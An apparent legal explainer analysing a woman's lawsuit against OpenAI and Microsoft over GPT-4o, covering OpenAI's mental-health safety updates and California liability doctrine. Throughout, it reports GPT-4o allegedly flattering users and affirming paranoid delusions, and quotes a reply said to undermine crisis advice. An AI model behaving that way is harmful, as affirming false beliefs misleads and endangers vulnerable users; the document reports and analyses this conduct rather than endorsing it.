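The pressure continued after OpenAI made ChatGPT safer. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

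### Break reminders and rerouted messages

OpenAI's main changes began in August 2025, when it added reminders that suggest a break during long sessions and made GPT-5 the default model. OpenAI said GPT-5 was a significant improvement over GPT-4o on sycophancy and emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). It has not published a figure showing whether the reminders lead people to stop.

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). By late September it was testing the switch. Turley said that ChatGPT switched models message by message, that the change was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

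This would complicate Lantieri's case if she was using ChatGPT that autumn, because a user who had chosen GPT-4o could have received some replies from GPT-5 in the same conversation. Her lawyers would need OpenAI's records to show which model wrote each reply.

### The October 2025 update

On October 3 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, and on October 27 it published the results in the same post as its 0.07 percent estimate. More than 170 clinicians had helped, by writing model answers, rating replies or advising the company. OpenAI measured the effect in three ways:

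| Type of conversation | Replies that passed the automated test, before and after | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in faulty replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 39% (677 replies) | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% (630 replies) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% (507 replies) | about 80% |

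The clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, while the automated test and the estimate for real use compared it with the GPT-5 of mid-August. The clinicians' result is therefore the most relevant to Lantieri, and it shows the smallest improvement. In conversations about psychosis or mania, the new model gave about 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for this comparison, so undesired replies should be less common in ordinary ones.

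The figures cannot be combined. If the update had 35 percent as many faults as August's GPT-5 and 61 percent as many as GPT-4o, then August's GPT-5 would have had about 1.7 times as many faults as GPT-4o. Au Yeung and colleagues found the opposite when they tested both models with simulated delusional users. The two percentages probably come from different conversations, graded by different standards.

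The clinicians also disagreed with one another on some replies, reaching the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time. If half the replies had been bad, two people guessing at random would have agreed 50 percent of the time, so the ratings are informative but far from exact. OpenAI wrote the standards, recruited the clinicians and ran the automated test.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that outside researchers agreed GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. The child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that emerged over many messages. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT team also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises, except when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

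OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5. OpenAI did not say until October that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. This is the clearest evidence that, while GPT-4o was the default model, OpenAI had no routine release test for the harm Lantieri alleges.

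### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day and because newer models offered the warmth and help with creative work that its admirers had wanted. The company did not mention delusions or lawsuits.

People briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal another reason, in a report that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. They said officials had explained in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because its potential for harm was hard to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer models.

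Both explanations may be true. The low usage supports the official one less than it seems to, because only paying subscribers could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Even so, 0.1 percent could have meant hundreds of thousands of people a day. On the other hand, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still use the model through the API, so even if OpenAI thought GPT-4o was too dangerous for ChatGPT, it was evidently still willing to sell access to it.

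### The safeguards in late 2026

In February 2026, nearly two years after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026).

Protections for teenagers now include parental controls, alerts to parents and software that estimates whether a user is under 18. In October, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas. Adults like Lantieri have fewer protections.

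Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a friend, relative or carer as a "trusted contact". ChatGPT may alert that person if automated systems and trained reviewers detect talk of self-harm that raises a serious safety concern, according to the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026). The feature is optional, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warned in September that someone in crisis might find it difficult to set up. A person with delusions that her family is plotting against her seems especially unlikely to name a relative.

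The same month, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious danger from one conversation to the next. They could help when a message looks harmless on its own but worrying alongside earlier ones. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates. An improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

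OpenAI limited the summaries to self-harm and harm to others. A user who grows more paranoid each week without mentioning violence or suicide would probably trigger neither a summary nor an alert to a trusted contact. Her main protection would be the model's training to recognise a possible delusion and avoid affirming it.

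## What must Lantieri prove against OpenAI and Microsoft?

OpenAI's testing and later fixes matter in court only if they help prove a legal claim. Lantieri's complaint isn't publicly available, so the best guide to her claims is other GPT-4o plaintiffs' complaints. Michael Lines's complaint, Tech Justice Law's complaint for Kristie Carrier and the Raines' original filing, *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, share three core claims: design defect, failure to warn and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. The Carrier and Raine families also sue for wrongful death, which does not apply to Lantieri because she survived.

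California judges give jurors standard instructions, known as CACI, that divide each claim into elements. In shortened form, the main ones are:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
| Design defect, consumer-expectations test | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect in a foreseeable use |
| Design defect, risk-benefit test | The design caused the harm; the maker must then prove that its benefits outweigh its risks |
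| Failure to warn, strict liability | The maker gave no adequate warning of a substantial danger that science knew of or could have discovered, and that ordinary users would not recognise |
| Negligent design | The maker took less care than a reasonably careful designer would have |
| Negligent failure to warn | The maker knew or should have known of the danger, and a reasonable maker would have warned of it |
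| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice cost the plaintiff money or property |

For every claim except the last, Lantieri must also prove that the defect, the missing warning or the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in causing her injuries.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products. In its court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI is also defending three suits in Florida over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court there that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

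California's Supreme Court adopted strict product liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a power tool threw a piece of wood at a man's head. The court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of injuries from defective products because injured people are usually powerless to protect themselves. That reasoning applies even when the product isn't solid. In 1985 California appeal courts applied strict liability to electricity delivered to a home (*Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric*) and to an aeronautical chart (*Fluor v. Jeppesen*), whose value lies almost entirely in its printed information.

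OpenAI's best precedent may be *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal case brought by two people who became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. The appeal court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. But it accepted that charts are products, because people use them as tools, and remarked that software might be one too if it fails to do its job.

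ChatGPT resembles both the chart and the book. Its reward training and memory feature are engineered parts of a tool, while a reply that agrees with a frightened user looks more like a sentence in a book. Lantieri's lawyers will want to present the case as one about engineering, but this is difficult because users encounter the engineering only through ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI can also argue that ChatGPT is a service, because it runs on OpenAI's own computers and users never receive a copy. California courts generally don't apply strict liability to services such as medical care. However, OpenAI supplied the same model to hundreds of millions of people, which is much closer to mass production than to a doctor treating one patient at a time.

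Judges have disagreed on this question in social media cases. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge in charge of California's coordinated cases, dismissed the product liability claims but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. A month later a federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, went through the apps feature by feature and allowed some product claims to continue. Neither ruling binds the San Francisco judge.

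### What *Garcia v. Character Technologies* decided

The best-known ruling on a chatbot comes from Florida, where Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

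Lawyers and commentators have read Conway's ruling in different ways. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) describes it as treating the chatbot as a product. The law firm Arnold & Porter, which advises companies, says in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) that the ruling left the product question open. The wording supports a reading between these two. Conway accepted that an app can be a product, but only for some claims and only at a stage when she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

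No higher court reviewed Conway's decision. She refused to certify an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the parties later settled. She also applied Florida law, so a California judge may follow her reasoning but doesn't have to.

Under Conway's distinction, Lantieri should be able to sue over a reward system that favoured agreement, or over a memory feature that kept bringing back a paranoid theme, but a claim that GPT-4o expressed a harmful idea would probably fail. The same reply could support either kind of claim, so the wording of her complaint matters a good deal.

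A short search found no later ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over the suicide of the Connecticut man who had killed his mother, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a ruling on overlapping cases, not on whether ChatGPT is a product. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as undecided.

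### The consumer-expectations test

If ChatGPT is a product, the next issue is whether its design was defective. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man was hurt while operating a high-lift loader on uneven ground. California's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product fell short of what ordinary consumers expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the design is then considered defective unless the maker proves that its benefits outweigh its risks.

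The consumer-expectations test suits a plaintiff with a shocking chat log. Jurors don't need an engineer to tell them that a car should not explode at a red light, and Lantieri's lawyers could argue that jurors don't need one to decide that a chatbot should not encourage paranoia. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines similarly argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

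OpenAI would answer with *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about ankle injuries in a car crash. The California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to products whose minimum safety people can judge from everyday experience. Ordinary drivers had no idea how the underside of that car should behave in such a crash, so the jury had to weigh the design's risks and benefits with the help of experts. Most people had never used a chatbot before late 2022, so OpenAI could argue that they had no settled expectations about how one should answer a person with paranoid thoughts.

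The strength of that argument depends largely on the content of GPT-4o's replies, which are not public. Few people could say how warmly a chatbot should respond to vague unease about a neighbour. But if the replies to Lantieri described an imaginary plot as real, most jurors would feel able to judge that for themselves.

The claim against the memory feature is weaker under this test, because people expect a feature called memory to remember things, and OpenAI told users about it. Memory is dangerous mainly when combined with sycophancy, and few users would know that. This lack of knowledge supports a failure-to-warn claim more than a claim based on what users expect.

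### Weighing risks against benefits

Under the risk-benefit test, once Lantieri proves that the design harmed her, the burden shifts to OpenAI to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jurors consider how serious and how likely the potential harm is, whether a safer design was feasible when the company supplied the product, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

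As a plausible safer design for sycophancy, OpenAI could have measured how often each new version endorsed false or paranoid beliefs, and held back any version that did so too often. It could also have given correctness more weight in the training reward when a message suggested a possible delusion. Its rival Anthropic had a test for sycophancy by 2022, which is good evidence that OpenAI could have measured it before releasing GPT-4o, but weaker evidence that OpenAI knew how to fix it.

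The main drawback of a detector for delusional users would be overly guarded replies. If it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would flag 800,000 people who were not delusional among 800 million weekly users. Most would lose very little. For example, a novelist might get an irritating question about her villain. But some people who say they are being followed are telling the truth, and a skeptical reply could discourage them from going to the police.

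Jurors don't use a formula, but simple arithmetic shows what the two sides would be arguing about. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the safer design prevents a serious injury to a given user, *H* the cost of such an injury, and *c* the yearly cost to each user of the more cautious replies. The safer design is worth having if

*q* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose the safer design would prevent one $5 million injury a year for every 10 million users. Then *q* × *H* is 50 cents per user, and the design is worthwhile if the caution costs each user less than 50 cents a year. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of *q*. Because the comparison is per user, the total number of users doesn't affect it. OpenAI therefore can't win the comparison merely by pointing out that ChatGPT helps an enormous number of people, since the safer design would still help most of them.

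OpenAI might do better to argue that *q* is tiny, or that the same warmth that harmed a few users comforted many others. The second argument has some support, since thousands of people protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and doctors in Denmark found patients who seemed to benefit from chatbots. Another drawback of a less flattering model is a drop in daily visits, but OpenAI's lawyers may not want to mention that to a jury.

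A safer memory feature could have kept a user's job and preferences while leaving out frightening beliefs stated without evidence. Leaving memory off until a user turned it on would have been simpler. Either change would make ChatGPT less convenient, and storing less can also be dangerous, because a chatbot with no record of last week's conversation can't detect that a user is getting worse. OpenAI's 2026 safety summaries, which carry warning signs between conversations, suggest that a company can store information selectively. But they came two years after GPT-4o's release, so Lantieri's experts would have to show that something similar was feasible when she was using it.

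### Failure to warn

A product with an acceptable design may still need a warning. ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. That notice covers errors such as a wrong date or a bad recipe, but not the chatbot's tendency to agree with users or the possibility that long conversations reinforce a paranoid belief. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes similar claims in the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose family alleges a defective design and a failure to warn.

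In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that even under strict liability, a maker is liable for failure to warn only if the risk was known or knowable when it supplied the product. The jury instruction refers to "generally accepted" scientific and medical knowledge.

The claim could therefore depend on how the judge describes the risk. If the risk is that chatbots cause psychosis, OpenAI can argue that scientists still don't generally accept this. Lantieri has much more evidence to cite if the risk is that a chatbot may strengthen a false belief by agreeing with it, because researchers had published on sycophancy before GPT-4o's release and OpenAI itself wrote about emotional reliance in August 2024.

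The date OpenAI supplied the product is also less clear than it would be for a ladder, which leaves the factory once. OpenAI supplied GPT-4o every day and could have put a new warning on every user's screen at almost no cost, so Lantieri's lawyers can argue that what the company knew by her fifth week counts too.

OpenAI might reply that it had no duty to warn all users of a danger to very few of them. California courts have dealt with a similar argument about allergies. In *Livingston v. Marie Callender's* (1999), a man with asthma said he had reacted to monosodium glutamate in a restaurant's soup, and the Court of Appeal let him argue that the restaurant should have warned him. The duty depends on whether a "substantial number" of people are sensitive to the ingredient. People prone to psychosis are a small share of ChatGPT's users but number in the millions. No court seems to have settled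 whether the share or the number matters for a chatbot.

Finally, Lantieri has to prove that a warning would have made a difference. The Court of Appeal threw out a verdict in *Huitt v. Southern California Gas* (2010) because the evidence didn't show that a warning would have prevented the accident. By the fifth week, a woman with paranoid delusions might have ignored a warning or decided it was part of the plot. A warning could have done more in the first week, or if a relative had seen it. Testimony from her family about how she responded to other advice would help.

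### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the jury judges OpenAI's conduct rather than the product. It weighs what the company knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is useful evidence for Lantieri, because its staff had discussed the risk and a rival was already measuring it. She can also cite OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to launch an update that expert testers thought felt slightly off.

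The allegation that OpenAI rushed its testing into one week helps Lantieri less than its prominence in the lawsuits suggests, because those tests had little to do with delusions. Her lawyers could present the rush as a sign of general carelessness, but they would still need to identify a precaution that would have protected her.

OpenAI can lose on strict liability but win on negligence if it took every reasonable precaution and GPT-4o was still less safe than ordinary users expected. In that case, the design was defective but the company wasn't careless. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, OpenAI can win on strict liability but still lose on negligence, because service providers also have a duty to take reasonable care. Negligence is therefore Lantieri's safest claim legally, though it requires more evidence about what happened inside the company.

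Tech Justice Law adds a claim of negligent undertaking for Michael Lines. The protective task OpenAI took on could be guiding distressed users towards help. Lantieri would have to show that OpenAI did this carelessly, and that its efforts either increased the danger or were relied on by someone. A published promise that ChatGPT handles such conversations safely would be better evidence than a private plan, because she could not have relied on a plan she never saw.

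### The Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law protects consumers as well as competitors. A plaintiff can prove that a business practice was unlawful by showing that it broke almost any other law. The Raines argue, for example, that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence.

A private plaintiff can only get back money the defendant took from her and ask for an injunction. She can't recover damages for a brain injury. She must also have lost money or property because of the practice. A subscription fee would be the simplest loss to prove, so it matters whether Lantieri was paying for ChatGPT. If she sues over misleading statements, she generally also has to show that she relied on them.

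A judge decides these claims without a jury. This one would probably bring Lantieri little money, but it lets her seek the safety controls she wants.

### What counts as a substantial factor

CACI defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, and it doesn't have to be the only cause. But the defendant's conduct was not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

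A vulnerable plaintiff can meet that definition. If Lantieri was exhausted or already prone to psychosis, and GPT-4o's agreement triggered an episode she would otherwise have avoided, both her condition and the chatbot were substantial factors. Under California law, OpenAI would also owe damages for the harm it caused even if a less vulnerable user would have been fine. If she was already ill and the chatbot made her worse, she can recover only for the worsening.

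Lantieri's claim concerns a defect in ChatGPT, so she has to show that a less sycophantic model, or one with a safer memory or a better warning, would probably have prevented her psychotic episode. It isn't enough to show that she would have stayed well without ChatGPT. She might have become just as ill talking to a well-designed chatbot, in which case the design did not cause the harm.

Her lawyers must also prove that the replies strengthened her paranoia, that the paranoia became a psychotic episode, and that the episode led her to leap from the vehicle. Doubt about each step lowers the chance that all of them are true. If a juror were 70 percent sure that GPT-4o caused the episode and 70 percent sure that the episode caused the leap, the chance that both were true would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, if the two doubts were independent. That is just short of "more likely than not". The link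 between the episode and the leap may be easy to prove, since her doctors and anyone else in the vehicle may be able to describe her state.

### The experts she needs

Jurors can't tell from common experience what causes psychosis, so Lantieri needs a medical expert. The expert must testify that the chatbot was a cause of her episode with "reasonable medical probability", which in practice means more likely than not. A computer scientist would also have to explain the defect and the safer design, ideally by replaying her chats.

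The judge can exclude an expert whose reasoning is speculative. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), where an expert had projected enormous lost profits for a very small company, California's Supreme Court told trial judges to act as "gatekeepers".

In *Cooper v. Takeda Pharmaceuticals* (2015), a trial judge rejected an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for a man's bladder cancer, because the expert had not ruled out every other possible cause. The Court of Appeal reinstated the jury's verdict. It held that an expert must address other causes that the evidence supports, but not every conceivable one. Lantieri's psychiatrist could therefore admit that Lantieri had other risk factors and still blame the chatbot, as long as he explained why.

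In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), patients in a coordinated proceeding said another diabetes drug had caused their heart failure. Their only expert on general causation relied heavily on a single study. The judge excluded him, and the companies won without a trial. Cooper's expert had several studies showing that the risk had more than doubled, but Lantieri has no study of that kind. Her experts would have to base their opinion on the chat logs, case reports, experiments on sycophancy and the timing of her symptoms. California doesn't require an expert to have a population study, but her case would be a hard test of how much a judge will accept without one.

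The same judge will also have to decide how much the jury hears about a plaintiff's private life. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors in California's next social media trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. OpenAI and Microsoft could similarly look for a loss, a family conflict or a period of illness that might explain Lantieri's episode.

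### When later safety fixes count as evidence

After Lantieri used GPT-4o, OpenAI may have made several changes that would have helped her. Under section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure taken after an event to prove that the defendant was negligent. Otherwise companies might put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault.

California makes a large exception for strict liability claims. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a truck maker had replaced an aluminium gearbox housing with a stronger iron one after an accident. The California Supreme Court let the plaintiff show this to the jury, holding that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to go on selling a dangerous product just to keep such evidence out of one trial. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), it extended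 the exception to new warnings.

Whether ChatGPT is a product therefore affects what the jury hears as well as which claims survive. If it is, Lantieri can use the October 2025 update as evidence that a safer design was possible. If only negligence is left, she can't use the update to show that OpenAI was careless, though she might still introduce it for another purpose, such as rebutting an OpenAI witness who testified that no such improvement was feasible. Even under strict liability, OpenAI could object that a model built in late 2025 is weak evidence of what engineers could do in 2024.

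Section 1151 also covers only measures taken after the event. If Lantieri was injured after April 2025, OpenAI had already withdrawn the sycophantic update, and her lawyers can use the update and its withdrawal even to prove negligence. They would argue that these put the company on notice.

Federal courts follow a different rule, which generally excludes evidence of later fixes even in product liability cases. The suit before Judge Seeborg is in federal court, so its jury might hear less about OpenAI's improvements than a state jury in San Francisco would, even though both cases concern GPT-4o.

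### What the verdict against Meta adds

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media. According to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026), the jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms, and found that the design features had caused addiction and harmed mental health. They awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

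The verdict is encouraging for Lantieri because it rested on negligence. Judge Kuhl had already dismissed the product liability claims, so K.G.M. won without a finding that Instagram is a product. The jury also accepted that software design can damage a person's mental health, although the companies disputed this and K.G.M. had other troubles in her life.

But the K.G.M. jury's verdict isn't a precedent, so it doesn't bind the court in San Francisco, and judges can reduce or overturn it. K.G.M. began using the platforms as a child, while Lantieri is suing over five weeks of use as an adult. K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked features like endless scrolling, which keep people looking at other users' posts, whereas Lantieri's lawyers attack the words that OpenAI's own model produced. This makes OpenAI's role more direct, but it also brings the case closer to the ideas and expressions that Judge Conway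 set apart in *Garcia*.

Stanford Law School goes too far in describing the legal set-up as identical in *K.G.M.* (the Los Angeles case), a New Mexico case against Meta, and a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT. The state brought the New Mexico case under a consumer-protection statute, and the $375 million that the jury ordered Meta to pay, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, was a civil penalty. Lantieri can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, because only public prosecutors can. The Los Angeles case helps her mostly in practical ways, by offering a way to present design as conduct and giving companies a reason to take such trials seriously.

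### The case against Microsoft

Plaintiffs' lawyers disagree about whether to sue Microsoft. Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks are living adults who say GPT-4o harmed them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025) and *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025) name OpenAI companies and Sam Altman as defendants, but not Microsoft. Lantieri, Rita Chesterton and the Connecticut heirs also sued Microsoft.

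Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. It held a 27 percent stake by January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-4o, Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider and sold OpenAI's models to its own customers. The Connecticut heirs allege that Microsoft "directly benefited" from GPT-4o, according to Carrier Management (2025).

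Lantieri needs to show something that Microsoft itself did, because profit alone doesn't make an investor liable. The law treats a company and its shareholders as separate, even when one shareholder owns most of the company, and Microsoft owns only 27 percent of OpenAI.

In 2023, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which approves either company's release of models above a certain capability level. This is the most promising fact for the case against Microsoft. Other complaints cite the board, and it is relevant to the Connecticut heirs' allegation, also reported by SpaceDaily, that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release. If the board reviewed GPT-4o, its minutes could show what Microsoft's representatives knew and whether they could have stopped the release.

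Lantieri's lawyers could use such evidence in at least three ways. The first is strict liability, under which a company can be responsible for a product it did not make if it helped bring that product to market. In *Bay Summit v. Shell Oil* (1996), Shell had supplied and promoted the plastic resin for leaky plumbing systems that other companies made. The Court of Appeal considered whether Shell gained financially from the sales, whether its role was necessary to get the product to consumers, and whether it had substantial influence over how others made or distributed it. Microsoft plainly gained from ChatGPT, and its computers were probably necessary to get it to consumers. The argument that Microsoft had substantial influence over how ChatGPT was made or distributed is weaker, unless the board had a real veto.

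If Microsoft agreed to review the safety of OpenAI's models and did it badly, Lantieri could also claim negligent undertaking, arguing that Microsoft had taken on a duty to users. The closest precedent favours Microsoft. Dow Chemical owned half of Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, and had studied the safety of silicones for that company. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), California's Supreme Court held that this research was too remote from the implants to make Dow Chemical liable to the women who received them. A board's approval of GPT-4o itself would be much less remote from the product than Dow Chemical's research was.

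Her lawyers could also claim that Microsoft aided and abetted OpenAI. They would have to prove that Microsoft gave OpenAI substantial help and actually knew that OpenAI was committing a wrong. Showing that Microsoft should have known would not be enough. Garcia brought such a claim against Google, which, according to Anderson Kill, allegedly provided computing infrastructure and investment to Character.AI despite known risks. Judge Conway let it go ahead, along with a claim that Google had supplied a component of the app, but the case settled before either claim was tested at trial. Google's technical role looks larger than Microsoft's, because Garcia alleged that the app included Google's own models, whereas OpenAI built GPT-4o.

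In January 2026 another judge, Gonzalez Rogers, sent Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI and Microsoft to trial, leaving a jury to decide whether Microsoft knowingly helped OpenAI betray its charitable mission. But that dispute was about money and control, and knowing about a partner's corporate plans is quite different from knowing that its chatbot might harm someone's mind.

Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly, but its most obvious defense is that Lantieri used OpenAI's app under OpenAI's terms, and that Microsoft neither designed the model's replies nor ran her account. If the board never reviewed GPT-4o, or could only give advice, Microsoft would have a good chance of getting out of the case before trial. Lantieri may not be able to find out what the board did and what authority it had until Microsoft has to hand over documents, so she must first plead enough about Microsoft's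 role to reach that stage.

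## What defences can the companies raise?

A search found no answer or motion from OpenAI or Microsoft in Lantieri's case, though they may have filed one. An answer is the document in which a defendant admits or denies the plaintiff's allegations and lists its defences. The search also found no ruling on such defences in the California ChatGPT cases that one judge is handling together. The best guide is therefore OpenAI's arguments in other cases, above all the answer it filed in San Francisco on November 25, 2025, to the Raine family's lawsuit.

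OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, says the chats in the Raines' complaint are selective and need context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal so that the public could not read them, but the family later chose to keep only part of them secret. OpenAI will probably make the same argument about Lantieri's chats. In February 2026 it said that cases like these involve many circumstances "often not reflected in the initial filings".

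### Earlier illness and other causes

OpenAI's main defence against the Raines is that ChatGPT did not cause their son's death, and its evidence comes largely from the boy's own messages. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI told the court that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and had said that people he trusted ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also counted more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people.

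That count helps OpenAI because it shows that some safeguards worked. But a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and undermine that advice in the next. Gizmodo quotes a reply in which ChatGPT allegedly told him, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." In Lantieri's case, OpenAI would look for replies that suggested seeing a doctor or questioned her fears, and for anything she wrote about past illness, drugs or stress.

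Her lawyers can answer with an old rule that a defendant responsible for an injury must compensate the injured person in full, even if a healthier person would not have been hurt. The California Court of Appeal applied the rule in *Rideau v. Los Angeles Transit Lines* (1954), and the standard jury instruction now includes it. OpenAI therefore can't avoid paying merely by showing that the same conversations would not have harmed most people.

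But the rule only determines how much a defendant owes once the plaintiff has proved a defect or carelessness and shown that it caused her harm. It doesn't help her prove any of those things, and a defendant doesn't have to pay for harm that would have happened anyway.

If the jury decides that Lantieri would have had a psychotic episode within two years even without ChatGPT, OpenAI could argue that, for the psychosis itself, it owes damages only for bringing the illness forward. That could remove much of the cost of psychiatric treatment. OpenAI could still have to pay for the brain injury, which is her most expensive, because a later episode might not have ended with a leap from a vehicle.

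Her chat history could also help both sides. If she told GPT-4o that she had been psychotic before, OpenAI would have evidence of another cause, but her lawyers could argue that the model kept agreeing with her despite this warning. A psychiatric history would help OpenAI more if it appeared in her medical records but not in the chats.

### Misuse and shared fault

OpenAI also blamed the way Adam Raine used ChatGPT. It argued that he had broken its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for "suicide" or "self-harm", as PolitiFact reported. It also cited his "failure to heed warnings" and argued that other people had failed to respond to his distress, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, 1001rss' repost of an NBC News report. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the boy had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to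 act".

In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. The defendant has to prove both. A ban on the misuse in OpenAI's terms of use may even weaken this defence, since companies usually ban only what they have foreseen.

The defence looks weaker still against Lantieri. Her lawyers say she had long conversations with a chatbot designed for conversation, and nothing public suggests that she tricked it or got round its safeguards. The ban on self-harm may not apply, because people in psychosis can put themselves in danger without meaning to hurt themselves.

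A more realistic goal for the companies is to reduce what they owe. California adopted comparative fault in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), under which a plaintiff's carelessness reduces her damages by her percentage of the blame but doesn't end her case. The state's Supreme Court extended this rule to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a suit over a driver who died after being thrown from his car. General Motors had pointed to evidence that he was drunk and not wearing his shoulder harness.

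The companies can also argue that other people share the fault. In a negligence case, each defendant can be made to pay all of the plaintiff's recoverable economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose Lantieri has $6 million in economic losses and $4 million in damages for pain and suffering, and the jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to OpenAI, 10 percent to Microsoft, 20 percent to Lantieri and 10 percent to someone she didn't sue.

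| | Economic losses | Pain and suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $6.0 million | $4.0 million |
| After subtracting Lantieri's 20 percent | $4.8 million | $3.2 million |
| Most that OpenAI could have to pay | $4.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Most that Microsoft could have to pay | $4.8 million | $0.4 million |

She can collect the $4.8 million only once, so she would get $7.6 million from the two companies together. The missing $0.4 million is the absent person's share of the pain and suffering, so OpenAI might want to blame a relative or doctor who isn't part of the lawsuit. Even a small share of the blame is dangerous for Microsoft, though that matters less while OpenAI can pay. Under strict liability the split can differ, because companies that supplied the same defective product generally can't divide the damages for pain and suffering between them.

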